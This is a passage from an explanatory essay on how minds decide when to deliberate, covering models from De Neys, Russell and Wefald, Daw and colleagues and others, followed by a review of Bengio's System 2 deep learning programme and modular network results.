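Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold. The table shows some cases with the threshold set, for illustration, at 0.5.

| Case | I1 | I2 | U | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intuition clearly stronger | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Two intuitions nearly equal | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
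| Only one intuition, and a strong one | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| No intuition | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |

Many people who give a biased answer would belong in the top row. The right answer has occurred to them, but too weakly to push U over the threshold. This would explain why they can feel some doubt about a wrong answer and still give it.

U also determines when deliberation stops, because thinking changes the strengths of the intuitions. If the person in the second row finds a reason to reject the weaker intuition, and its strength drops from 0.6 to 0.1, U falls to 0.4 and deliberation ends. Thinking can also prolong deliberation. Someone who looks for an argument in favour of the large tray and finds none will trust that intuition less, which brings the two strengths closer together and raises U. But people often deliberate only to justify the answer that tempted them. If they succeed, they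 become more confident, U falls, and deliberation ends even if the answer is wrong.

De Neys calls this a working model and expects the formula to change. He points out that two weak intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying by both strengths, so that U = (1 − |I1 − I2|) × I1 × I2, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong one. But the new formula gives zero uncertainty when there is no intuition at all, so nobody would ever start working out 17 × 24. De Neys also acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that practice turns deliberate answers into intuitive ones, which the model relies on.

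### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson, whose two-response method is used in much of this research, had already proposed a simpler trigger. She argues that every intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, an immediate sense of how likely it is to be correct, and that a weak feeling prompts further thought. In the 2011 experiments that introduced the method, she and her colleagues asked people to rate how right their first answer felt before reconsidering it. When the rating was low, people spent longer reconsidering and were more likely to change their answer. Ratings tended to be higher when the first answer had come quickly. De Neys thinks the feeling of rightness plays the same part as uncertainty does in his account when there is only one intuition, and he would like to merge the two accounts.

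The feeling of rightness helps to predict when people will think again, but the bat-and-ball problem shows that it is an unreliable guide to when they should. Neither account includes the stakes. Under the formula for U, a person equally unsure about a question worth 10 cents and one worth $10,000 would think equally hard about both. De Neys suggests adding an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the person could be doing, so that people eventually give up on a problem they can't solve. He leaves this as speculation, but a theory from artificial intelligence starts from costs and benefits.

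### The value of thinking further

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning. They treated each further piece of thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[U(best answer after c)] − U(best answer now) − cost(c)

Here U is the expected payoff of an answer, given what the person believes at the time, and is unrelated to De Neys's uncertainty. E is the average over the possible results of the thinking. A person should think further if some computation has a positive value, and otherwise answer.

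Thinking is therefore worthwhile only if it might change the answer and the change would matter, so uncertainty alone is not enough to justify it. De Neys illustrates his model with a man called Steve, who likes ice cream and cupcakes equally and therefore has to deliberate about which dessert to choose. According to the VOC formula, Steve should usually just pick one, since neither choice could disappoint him much. Thinking would be worthwhile only if he might discover something that made one dessert clearly better.

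A small example shows when two modes are worth having. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and slow thinking costs 1 cent. On easy questions, which make up 80% of the total, the fast answer is right 90% of the time and the slow answer 95%. On hard questions the figures are 50% and 90%. Slow thinking adds an average of 0.5 cents on an easy question, for a net loss of 0.5 cents, and 4 cents on a hard one, for a net gain of 3 cents. The table gives the average earnings per question in cents, after the cost of thinking.

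| Policy | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Always slow | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Fast on easy, slow on hard | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

Perfect switching earns 0.4 cents more per question than always thinking slowly, so switching is worthwhile only if telling easy questions from hard ones costs less than that. The gain depends on the price of slow thinking. If slow thinking cost less than 0.5 cents, it would pay on every question, and if it cost more than 4 cents, it would never pay, so one mode would be enough in either case. The gain is largest, at 0.56 cents, when slow thinking costs 1.2 cents, because always thinking fast and always thinking slowly then earn the same.

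Real switches make mistakes. Let h be the share of hard questions that a switch sends to slow thinking, and f the share of easy questions that it sends there. If slow thinking costs 1 cent, average earnings are 8.2 + 0.6h − 0.4f cents, before the cost of the switch. A switch that sends 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones to slow thinking earns 8.6 cents. Always thinking slowly earns 8.4 cents, so the switch is worth having only if it costs less than 0.2 cents. A switch that catches less than a third of the hard questions does worse than always thinking slowly, even if it is free and never sends an easy question to slow thinking.

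A switch that ignores the question has h equal to f. It earns between 8.2 and 8.4 cents and can never beat the better of the two fixed policies. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) uses this kind of switch in an economic model of human choice. System 2 picks the best option with a fixed probability, and otherwise System 1 picks at random, favouring options that are more attractive or noticeable. When fitted to earlier data on choices between outcomes at different times, the model did better than several standard models of choice. A good fit to choices alone is therefore weak evidence about what triggers deliberation, since a model with no trigger can also fit well.

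### Deciding whether to think is also thinking

Computing VOC exactly with Russell and Wefald's formula would require considering every result that further thinking might have, and all the additional thinking that each result might make worthwhile. This can take more work than solving the original problem. Deciding first whether that work is worth doing raises the same question again, creating an infinite regress.

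The regress stops if the system can estimate the value of thinking with little effort and without a further decision. The estimate could come from experience. Someone who has done many multiplications knows at a glance that 17 × 24 will take work, because similar problems always have. More generally, a learner could record each problem's features, such as its length and type, and how much thinking improved the answer, then use these records to predict the gain from thinking about a new problem. Researchers have proposed that people learn to choose their mental operations in roughly this way. Most of the effort then goes into learning, and each later prediction takes almost none. This fits De Neys's requirement that the decision to deliberate be intuitive, and it would also let that decision depend on the stakes and on the time and effort thinking takes.

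Learned estimates of the gain from deliberating can be wrong, however. The bat-and-ball problem looks like the easy sums on which quick answers have always worked, so a learner expects little gain from checking. Further learning may not correct this, because a person who never thinks twice about such problems never finds out that thinking would have helped, unless someone points out the mistake. To keep the estimates accurate, a learner has to deliberate now and then when it seems unnecessary.

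Another way to make the decision easier is to have fewer options. *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (Milli, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) assumes that people choose among a few systems that do different amounts of computation, instead of weighing every possible amount. It calculates how many systems a person with limited resources should have, both for a single choice between two options and for planning a sequence of actions with uncertain results. The best number depends on how variable the environment is and how demanding it is to choose between systems. When the best number is two, one system is fast and makes more errors, and the other is slow and accurate, as in dual-process theories.

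In the example above, fast answers alone would earn the most if every question were easy. If questions ranged widely in difficulty, a third mode of medium length might earn a little more, but only if the gain outweighed the added effort of choosing among three. Milli and colleagues therefore give a reason why two systems can be a sensible design, but they do not show that the human mind has exactly two. That depends on how variable people's problems are and how much effort the choice takes.

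### Choosing between habit and planning

Researchers on animal learning had faced a similar question, and their experiments could show which of two modes an animal was using. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, for example by pairing them with illness, and see whether the rats still press the lever. They deliver no food during this test, so that the rats can't learn anything new from it. Moderately trained rats press much less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, which psychologists regard as the mark of a habit.

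Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with two ways of estimating how much an action is worth. Both aim at the same quantity. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the maximum is the value of the best action available there, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. A planning process, which Daw and colleagues call tree search, learns the probabilities and evaluates the formula when it needs an answer. If the pellets lose their value, the value it computes for pressing the lever falls at once. A habit process stores a single number for each action and looks it up. This takes hardly any computation, but the number stays out of date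 until the rat presses the lever and experiences the worse result.

In the model of Daw and colleagues, each process estimates the value of an action and its own uncertainty about that value, and the less uncertain process controls the choice. Planning is more certain at first because it uses each experience more efficiently. The model also assumes that every step of planning adds a little error, and that the task may change, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant. After long training, the habit process becomes more certain about pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food. Planning remains more certain about entering the magazine, which is only one step away. It also remains more certain when rats learn two actions for two different foods, because they then have less experience of each.

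The simulations reproduced the rats' behaviour qualitatively, including the finding that rats with two actions and two foods stay sensitive to a loss of value even after extensive training. Daw and colleagues did not try to fit exact rates of pressing. The evidence about the magazine was also weaker, because the effect in the experiment they relied on was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats. Evidence from brain damage supports the idea of two separate processes. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum do not form the habit and still respond to a loss of value after long training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex behave habitually after only moderate training.

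The model selects habit only because each step of planning is assumed to add error. Without that assumption, planning would always be at least as certain, since it makes better use of the same experience. The assumption is reasonable, because searching through many possible futures is prone to error, but Daw and colleagues did not measure this error. The simulated model also runs both processes every time and compares the results, as in Sloman's parallel account, so it explains which process to trust but does not save the effort of planning. Daw and colleagues point out that an animal could instead compare uncertainties at each step of the search, continue if the likely gain justified the time and energy, and otherwise fall back on the stored value. That would be Russell and Wefald's rule, with habit as the default.

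### How much control to exert

Deliberation can also vary in amount. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen took account of this in 2013 with their theory of the expected value of control. Cognitive control is the ability to override an automatic response in favour of one's current goal. Psychologists often study it with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may itself name a different colour, such as RED in blue ink. Reading is automatic, so naming the ink takes effort. In the theory, the value of a particular control signal is

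EVC(signal) = Σ P(outcome given the signal) × value(outcome) − cost(signal)

and the brain selects the signal with the highest value. According to *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models*, a signal has an identity, which specifies the task (name the ink, say), and an intensity, which specifies how much control to apply. The intensity makes the theory more flexible than a simple switch. In the example with the 10-cent questions, suppose that a more thorough kind of thinking cost 2 cents and was right on 95% of hard questions. It would earn 7.5 cents, less than the 8 cents from ordinary slow thinking, so a person should deliberate on hard questions but not as much as possible.

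The theory assumes that habits are defaults and that control is costly. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that control takes over when the default would not bring the desired outcome. The theory gives a central role to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of the conflict-sensitive region that was active when base rates clashed with a stereotype. A single case of brain damage adds slight evidence for this role. *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* describes a patient with damage to the anterior cingulate who, unlike healthy people, could not report which Stroop trials were harder.

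*Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (2025) also treats effort as a trade-off between costs and gains, but describes the underlying computations as still unclear. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) questions the behavioural evidence for one newly proposed control mechanism, and therefore the predictions about the brain based on it. It accepts that people control their decisions, for example by changing how certain they need to be before committing. The cost of control is also hard to measure. If researchers infer it from the effort people make, almost any amount of effort will appear optimal, so they need a separate measure.

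### Two policies from one objective

All these models assume two or more modes and describe how to choose between them. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why there should be two at all. It starts from a principle in statistics that the best model M of data D minimises L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe whatever the model fails to predict. A simple model that captures most of the data therefore does better than a complicated one that also fits the noise.

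Moskovitz and colleagues applied this principle to behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They trained an artificial agent with a control policy π, which determines what the agent does, and a default policy π0, which acts as a compressed summary of it. Training maximises

E[R] − λ[L(π0) + L(π|π0)]

where R is reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty in brackets. The agent loses points if the default policy is complicated, and also if the control policy departs from it. Each policy is a recurrent network with the same inputs. Noise in the default network limits how much information it can use, which keeps it simple.

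Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues varied the penalty on complexity and measured the total description length in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an earlier version of the paper. With a heavy penalty, the default policy was almost random and the control policy had to depart from it constantly. With a light penalty, the default policy chose the right action nearly every time, but only by becoming very complicated. The total was shortest at an intermediate penalty, where the default policy handled common situations and the control policy handled the exceptions.

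The same design reproduced several findings about people and animals. On the Stroop task, the default network learned to respond to the written word and ignore the instruction, while the control network followed the instruction. Like people, the agent took longest to name the ink colour when the word named a different colour. When given a choice, it preferred a version of the task with fewer such conflicts. In a navigation task, removing the control network made the agent head for its most frequent destination regardless of the goal it was given, much like patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. The longer the agent had practised a rewarded action, the longer it kept doing it after the action stopped affecting the reward.

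The results are weaker for a two-stage choice task that psychologists use to separate habit from planning. The two networks split into one that planned and one that acted from habit only when Moskovitz and colleagues chose the settings carefully. With many other settings, behaviour was mixed, and either pattern could appear in either network. This flexibility is partly an advantage, because people and animals also show mixed behaviour on this task, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Here too the comparisons are qualitative. The researchers tested whether the agent showed the same patterns as people, but did not fit its scores to theirs.

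Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the agent learned new navigation and movement tasks faster than a similar agent trained without the penalty. This is a practical reason to keep a simple set of habits, apart from any resemblance to people. But the model contains no switch, because both networks run at every step and the control network always determines the action. An agent that follows its habits perfectly therefore does as much computation per step as one that overrides them. The penalty is measured in bits of information and does not include the computation needed to run the second network.

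## What did Bengio propose, and did the networks built on it work?

Moskovitz and colleagues used neural networks to explain how people and animals behave. Yoshua Bengio instead asked what theories about people imply for the design of neural networks. Bengio works at the Mila institute in Montreal and is one of the founders of deep learning (DL), the training of neural networks with many layers. In December 2019 he gave an invited lecture at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In the lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL".

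### The 2019 lecture

Bengio's slides described System 1 as intuitive, fast, unconscious, habitual and non-linguistic, and System 2 as slow, logical, sequential, conscious and linguistic. Psychologists would object to parts of this, since reading is linguistic but automatic, and Evans and Stanovich do not define the distinction by speed or consciousness. But most of the designs that followed rely on the narrower idea that deliberate thought handles only a few items at a time. This limit on working memory is among the better-supported parts of the psychology.

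Bengio mainly wanted System 2 to improve generalisation. Standard learning theory guarantees good results only on new data from the same source as the training data, but an agent acting in the world keeps meeting data from other sources, partly because its own actions change things. People cope by recombining what they know. Someone trapped in a car can work out, without ever having seen it done, that a headrest will break the window. Neural networks in 2019 were poor at this. They also needed many examples, often labelled by hand, and made errors that no person would make. Bengio doubted that larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough.

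Symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to manipulate, was good at recombining known pieces. Bengio wanted this ability without using symbolic AI, which is bad at learning from large amounts of data, handling uncertainty and connecting its symbols to sensory data such as camera images. He also rejected putting a symbolic reasoner on top of a neural network. The reasoner would lose the network's ability to capture how goals and background knowledge change the meaning of a fact, and to represent similar things by similar patterns of numbers.

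The lecture ended with the hypothesis that System 2 needs a good System 1 to be efficient. For example, a planner can examine only a few of what may be astronomically many possible plans, so a quick process has to propose the promising ones. Some psychologists hold the stronger view that deliberation is just a series of quick steps. On either view, a System 2 network would extend the existing kind of network and could not replace it.

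### The consciousness prior

Bengio had sketched a mechanism two years earlier in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). He used "consciousness" to mean only what a person is aware of at a given moment and can report, and left subjective experience aside. A prior is an assumption that a learner brings to its data. The assumption here is that a thought involves only a few things at once but is still true or useful.

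The proposal has two states. The first is large:

hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is what the agent observes at time t, F is a recurrent network, and hₜ is a long list of numbers that summarises everything the agent currently has to go on. Bengio compares it to the content of almost the whole brain, nearly all of it unconscious. The second state is tiny:

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

C is an attention mechanism that picks a few elements of hₜ, taking the previous thought cₜ₋₁ into account. The random noise zₜ lets the same situation lead to different thoughts, which helps an agent explore possible plans or interpretations.

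A third network, the verifier V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ), compares the present state with a thought from k steps earlier and outputs a number for how well they agree. Suppose the agent sees a leaning pile of blocks and forms the thought that the pile will fall off the table. Even people can't predict, pixel by pixel, where each block will land, but whether the pile falls is a yes-or-no fact that the verifier can check a second later. Training on such checks should push the network towards representing the world in terms of things like "pile" and "fall".

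To be checked against a later observation, a thought has to include which thing it is about as well as what it predicts. If the agent predicted "on the floor" and the blocks are still on the table, the two descriptions have little in common, and a network that only looked for similar patterns might never match them. Bengio therefore suggested storing a name (a key) with each value, as attention mechanisms already do, so that the network can match the two descriptions and use the difference between them as an error signal.

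Bengio called the choice of training objective for the attention mechanism an open question, which leaves a large gap in the proposal. Good predictions cannot be the only goal, because the mechanism would learn to pick whatever is trivially predictable, such as that the wall will still be there in a second. He thought the agent's eventual reward would have to guide attention, perhaps with some pressure towards variety. The paper reports no experiments and recommends starting with small artificial ones.

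The 2017 text doesn't mention Kahneman or System 2. Bengio added them in a revision dated December 2019, the month of the lecture, where he tied the idea to System 2 and to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. So the design was not derived from dual-process theory, and doubts about that theory do little to weaken it.

The revision also gave the assumption a mathematical form, the sparse factor graph. A joint probability distribution over variables V₁ to Vₙ says how likely every combination of their values is. A factor graph writes it as a product:

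P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … / Z

Each factor f depends only on its own subset S of the variables, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The graph is sparse if every subset is small. A full probability table for 20 yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰ entries, more than a million, whereas 20 factors with three variables each need only 20 × 8 = 160 numbers.

Bengio's standard example is the sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground," which makes a strong prediction from very few variables. In *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2021) drew it as a small graph in which the ball's current position, the hand holding it and the act of dropping it determine the ball's position a moment later. The same relation holds for a phone, or for an unknown object called a zog. Pixels are not related this way, because knowing three pixels of an image rarely tells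 you much about a fourth. If the important variables interact only a few at a time, a reasoner needs to consider only a few at each step, so a small working memory is not much of a limitation.

The argument relies heavily on language, though. The sentence about the ball is a safe prediction partly because listeners fill in what it leaves out, such as that there is no table under the hand. Sentences may also be short more because speakers have limited memory than because of how the world is put together. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, accept the first point, describing words as mostly pointers to intuitive knowledge that people cannot express. On the second, they speculate that a small working memory may be how evolution gave people sparse models of the world.

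### A list of assumptions to build in

In a paper revised in 2022, Goyal and Bengio turned the programme into a list of inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some rules to others. A learner needs such preferences because many different rules fit any finite set of training examples. No preference is best for all problems. Neural networks already have some inductive biases. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, which amounts to assuming that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. Goyal and Bengio proposed adding assumptions that they thought people rely on in conscious thought. The table lists simplified versions of these, with examples mostly from their paper.

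| Assumption | Example | What it should buy |
|---|---|---|
| People can put high-level variables into words | "Door", as opposed to a patch of brown pixels | Language helps the network find useful concepts |
| These variables are causes and effects | Altitude affects temperature, and not the reverse | Correct predictions about the results of actions |
| Changes in the data have a few local causes | Someone locks a door in a maze | Little to relearn when things change |
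| Some things are stable and others are not | How to see a door, against which doors are locked | Slow learning for the first, fast learning for the second |
| Each dependency involves few variables | The dropped ball | Strong predictions from little information |
| Knowledge is generic | Any hungry person looks for food | Old rules apply to new people and objects |
| Relevant causal chains are short | A memory links today's problem to an event long ago | Easier learning over long stretches of time |
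| Expectations combine with the senses | Walking into a dark but familiar room | Resistance to noise and distraction |

Only some of these concern slow thinking. Most are claims about the structure of the world that a fast network could incorporate just as well. The paper comes closest to dual-process theory when it describes how someone learning a foreign language first applies grammar rules slowly and with effort, then gradually does so out of habit, and may finally forget the rules.

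Goyal and Bengio said that larger datasets and more computing power were "important but insufficient" without additional inductive biases. Their own analysis weakened this claim. They described inductive biases as training data in disguise, meaning that a learner without the right assumptions can make up for them with more data, and they added that even a good assumption may help less when the dataset is very large. They suspected that assumptions about recombining parts might be worth exponentially more data, in which case no realistic dataset could replace them. They also admitted that nobody yet knew how to combine the items on the list efficiently in a single system.

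### Modules that compete for the input

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), with Bengio as one of the senior authors, introduced the first well-known network built along these lines. The design assumes that most things in the world behave independently most of the time. Two balls bouncing around a box, for example, affect each other only when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network connects everything to everything, so to represent k independent processes it would have to learn to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its connections to exactly zero, which is 83% for six processes.

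Goyal and colleagues therefore divided the network's state among several modules, each with its own weights. Every time an input arrives, four things happen:

1. Each module computes a query from its current state and compares it with the parts of the input. A dummy input made of zeros is among them, and a module that finds nothing relevant gives most of its attention to the dummy.
2. The modules that pay least attention to the dummy win. Their number is fixed in advance, for example four out of six.
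3. The winners update their states, each using its own weights. The losers stay exactly as they were.
4. The winners read from all the modules, including the losers, through a second attention step. A module that has nothing to do with the present input may still hold something useful from earlier.

The design uses fewer weights than an ordinary network of the same width, so if it does better, greater size is not the reason. Connecting 600 units all to one another takes 360,000 weights, while six modules of 100 units take 6 × 10,000 = 60,000, plus a small number for attention.

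In one test the network read a short sequence of characters, then a long run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the characters. It trained with 50 blanks and was tested with 200. In another test, the network read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. It trained on 14-by-14-pixel images and then had to recognise larger ones, which have much longer empty stretches. The main comparison was with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network at the time. The relational memory core in the table is a recurrent network whose memory slots all exchange information at every step.

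| Network | Copying: error with 200 blanks | Digits, 16 × 16 | Digits, 19 × 19 | Digits, 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 0.00 | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | – | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | – | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM, 600 units | 3.56 | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Relational memory core | 0.13 | 89.6% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
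| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The copying results clearly favor the modular networks. All the networks in the table copied perfectly with 50 blanks, but only the modular ones did so with 200, whether they had two, three or four active modules. The digit results are less convincing. With four active modules the network was well ahead on the larger images, but with five it did worse than the LSTM at 19 by 19 and about the same at 24 by 24. It did better with all six active than with five, so the results don't improve steadily as fewer modules are active, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Even the best network misread most of the largest images.

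Other tests were closer to the motivating idea. After training on videos of four bouncing balls, the modular network predicted the movements of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and doubling the LSTM's size barely changed the gap. In a grid world where an agent had to fetch a particular object, the modular network solved the task perfectly when the distracting objects were familiar and did much better than the LSTM when they were new. Goyal and colleagues also substituted it for the LSTM in an Atari-playing agent, with all other settings unchanged, and scores improved.

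The ablations support parts of the design. Removing communication between modules hurt performance on copying and on the digits. Removing the competition for input made the Atari agent much worse, though it still beat the LSTM, so competition explains only part of the gain there. Goyal and colleagues said they were not trying to beat highly optimised networks, so their results show that separate modules can help when a task has separate parts, but not how the design compares with a well-tuned network.

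This network implements Bengio's assumption that things interact sparsely, but it does not implement slow deliberation. It takes one step per input, like an LSTM, and always activates the same number of modules, so it cannot use more computation on a harder problem.

A sequel, *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021), introduced two speeds, though of learning rather than thinking. It updated the weights of the active modules often, over short stretches of experience, and the weights of the attention mechanisms less often, over stretches four times as long, because pieces of knowledge may need quick adjustment while the ways of connecting them stay the same. In a range of grid-world tasks, the agent learned from fewer examples than either an LSTM or the original modular network, with larger gains on harder tasks. It worked much less well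 when attention learned fast and the modules slowly, which shows that having two speeds was not enough by itself.

### A shared workspace

In the original modular network, each module could read directly from every other. Global workspace theory suggests restricting this communication. In Baars's theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. They can share information widely only through a small common workspace, whose contents reach all of them at once. For example, a driver can steer home out of habit while talking to a passenger, but if a child runs into the road, the child takes over the workspace and every process has to respond, including the one that was handling the conversation.

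Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built this into neural networks. The workspace is a small set of memory slots, M, and each step of processing has two parts. First the modules write to it:

M ← softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

This is ordinary attention, with queries Q from the slots and keys K and values V from the modules. QKᵀ holds the relevance scores, dividing by √d (where d is the length of a key) keeps them in a reasonable range, and softmax turns them into the weights each slot uses to average the modules' values. In a stricter version, only the few modules with the highest scores can write to the slots. In the second part, every module queries the slots and adds the result to its own state. The same method works for a transformer if each input position counts as a module.

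This also saves computation. If 100 modules all attend to one another, they need 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. With eight slots, they need 800 to write and 800 to read. That saving alone could justify a workspace, whether or not the theory of consciousness is correct.

The clearest evidence that the size of the channel matters comes from another bouncing-ball task. Goyal and colleagues took a baseline modular network whose modules communicated in pairs and replaced this communication with workspaces of various sizes. The separation score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well the network keeps different balls in different modules.

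| Slots in the workspace | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Five slots worked best, and ten were hardly better than no workspace, which suggests that the benefit did not come simply from adding memory. The best number probably depends on how many objects a task contains, and this result comes from a single task, so it is weak evidence of a connection to human working memory, which also holds fewer than ten items.

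The gains were smaller in other tests. In one, networks were given videos of objects moving on a six-by-six grid and had to identify a particular object's final position, even if another object covered it. A transformer with a workspace was right 71.3% of the time and an ordinary transformer 70.8%. Results for each varied by about 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs, so the difference is too small to mean much, though the paper presents it as confirmation. The Set Transformer, which also uses less computation by not comparing every pair of positions, reached only 65.3%. In the Atari experiments, modular agents trained on one game and then on another. Across 36 pairs of games, adding a workspace to the same modules improved the median score by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second.

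In his 2021 lecture, Bengio showed a larger effect from a draft paper. An agent had to find a goal in mazes of four connected rooms it had never seen. It succeeded 96% of the time with a workspace, 72% with modules alone and 62% with an LSTM. He also reported gains from restricting the messages modules can send each other. When a transformer's internal messages had to come from a fixed vocabulary, its accuracy on one type of question about relations between objects in a picture rose from 76% to 88%. Accuracy barely changed on the easiest questions, where the ordinary transformer was already right almost 98% of the time.

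All these tasks were small and artificial, and most had separate objects or phases that suited the design, which is reasonable for a first test. But a network may do well on bouncing balls because its modules have specialised, each following one ball, or for a more ordinary reason, such as being easier to train.

### Do the modules really specialise?

Bengio helped test this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022), which used artificial data for which the researchers knew the right division of labour. Each example consists of some numbers and a label for the rule that produces the answer. If the numbers are 1 and 2, one label might call for adding them and another for multiplying them. A modular network should devote one module to each rule, and the researchers always gave it as many modules as rules.

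They compared four models, which differ in how they decide which module handles an example.

| Model | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nobody, because there is one big network |
| Modular | The modules themselves, using the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A separate selector that sees only the rule label |
| GT-Modular | The researchers, who assign each rule its own module |

In the two middle models, the final answer is a weighted average of the modules' answers, with weights learned in training. The last model represents perfect specialisation, which designers can't normally build in because the rules behind real data are unknown. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, varying the number of rules (from 2 to 32), the size of the networks and the type of network inside the modules (feedforward, attention or recurrent). They tested each model on data like its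 training data and on data with more extreme numbers or longer sequences.

Networks with perfect specialisation performed best in most comparisons and trained faster. Their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn how to divide the work usually did better than the single large network, but often only slightly, and with few rules the large network did as well or sometimes better.

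The reason was that the modules did not divide the work properly. One failure was collapse, in which some modules do nothing and others have to cover several rules. Mittal and colleagues measured it in the least-used module as

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. If four modules each do a quarter of the work, collapse is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. If one of them never does anything, it is 1. Modules can also share the work equally and still not specialise, since choosing a module at random would give a collapse of zero while every module handled every rule. Other measures therefore checked whether each module kept to its own rule. The trained networks did better than random choice on specialisation but were far from perfect, and both problems became worse as the number of rules grew, which is exactly when specialisation would have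 been most valuable. Showing the selector only the rule label helped slightly.

This is a serious result for the programme because the data were designed for modules. If ordinary training does not find the right modules when the data include a label for the rule that applies, it is less likely to find them in video or text. The result does not directly refute the earlier networks. Mittal and colleagues tested a simpler mixture of modules, without a workspace or the strict competition in which losing modules stay unchanged, and they did not tune each model's training settings. They also gave every model unlimited fresh data. If inductive biases substitute for training data, modules should help most when data are scarce, a case they did not test.

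Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need additional inductive biases to specialise, such as a penalty that spreads the work evenly across modules. The networks had the modular structure but needed something else to make them use it, whereas the original hope was that building in the right structure would make the right kind of knowledge emerge.

### What became of the programme

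By 2021 Bengio was calling System 2 "DL 2.0", and his lecture that year ended with a list of open questions. Some resembled the one he had left open in 2017, such as how a network can learn which object or event deserves attention. Another was how to combine fast, habitual inference with slow, step-by-step inference.

In the lecture, Bengio also separated a model of how the world works from the policies that use it. An agent can try a dangerous action in its world model first, but searching through all possible plans takes too long. It therefore also needs a fast policy for acting, which it can train using the model. A second, internal policy selects what to imagine next, and Bengio equated this policy with thinking. The division resembles the one Daw and colleagues made between habit and planning, except that in Bengio's version planning also trains the habit.

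In *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mingde Zhao, Bengio and colleagues built a planning agent of this kind. At each planning step, a bottleneck limits the agent to considering a few of the objects around it. In small test environments, the bottleneck helped the agent transfer what it had learned to new layouts. The agent follows the consciousness prior more closely than the modular networks do, because it imagines a series of steps before it acts and attends to only a few things in each.

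Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, address the question of fast and slow inference. A problem often has many possible explanations or designs, and the usual way to sample good ones is a long random search that starts again for every new problem. A GFlowNet learns to build a candidate piece by piece, producing each one with a probability proportional to its score. If three candidates score 1, 1 and 2, it should produce them 25%, 25% and 50% of the time. The search happens during training, and each sample is quick after that. The first application was designing molecules, and in 2023 Edward Hu and colleagues used the method to train a language model to sample chains of thought.

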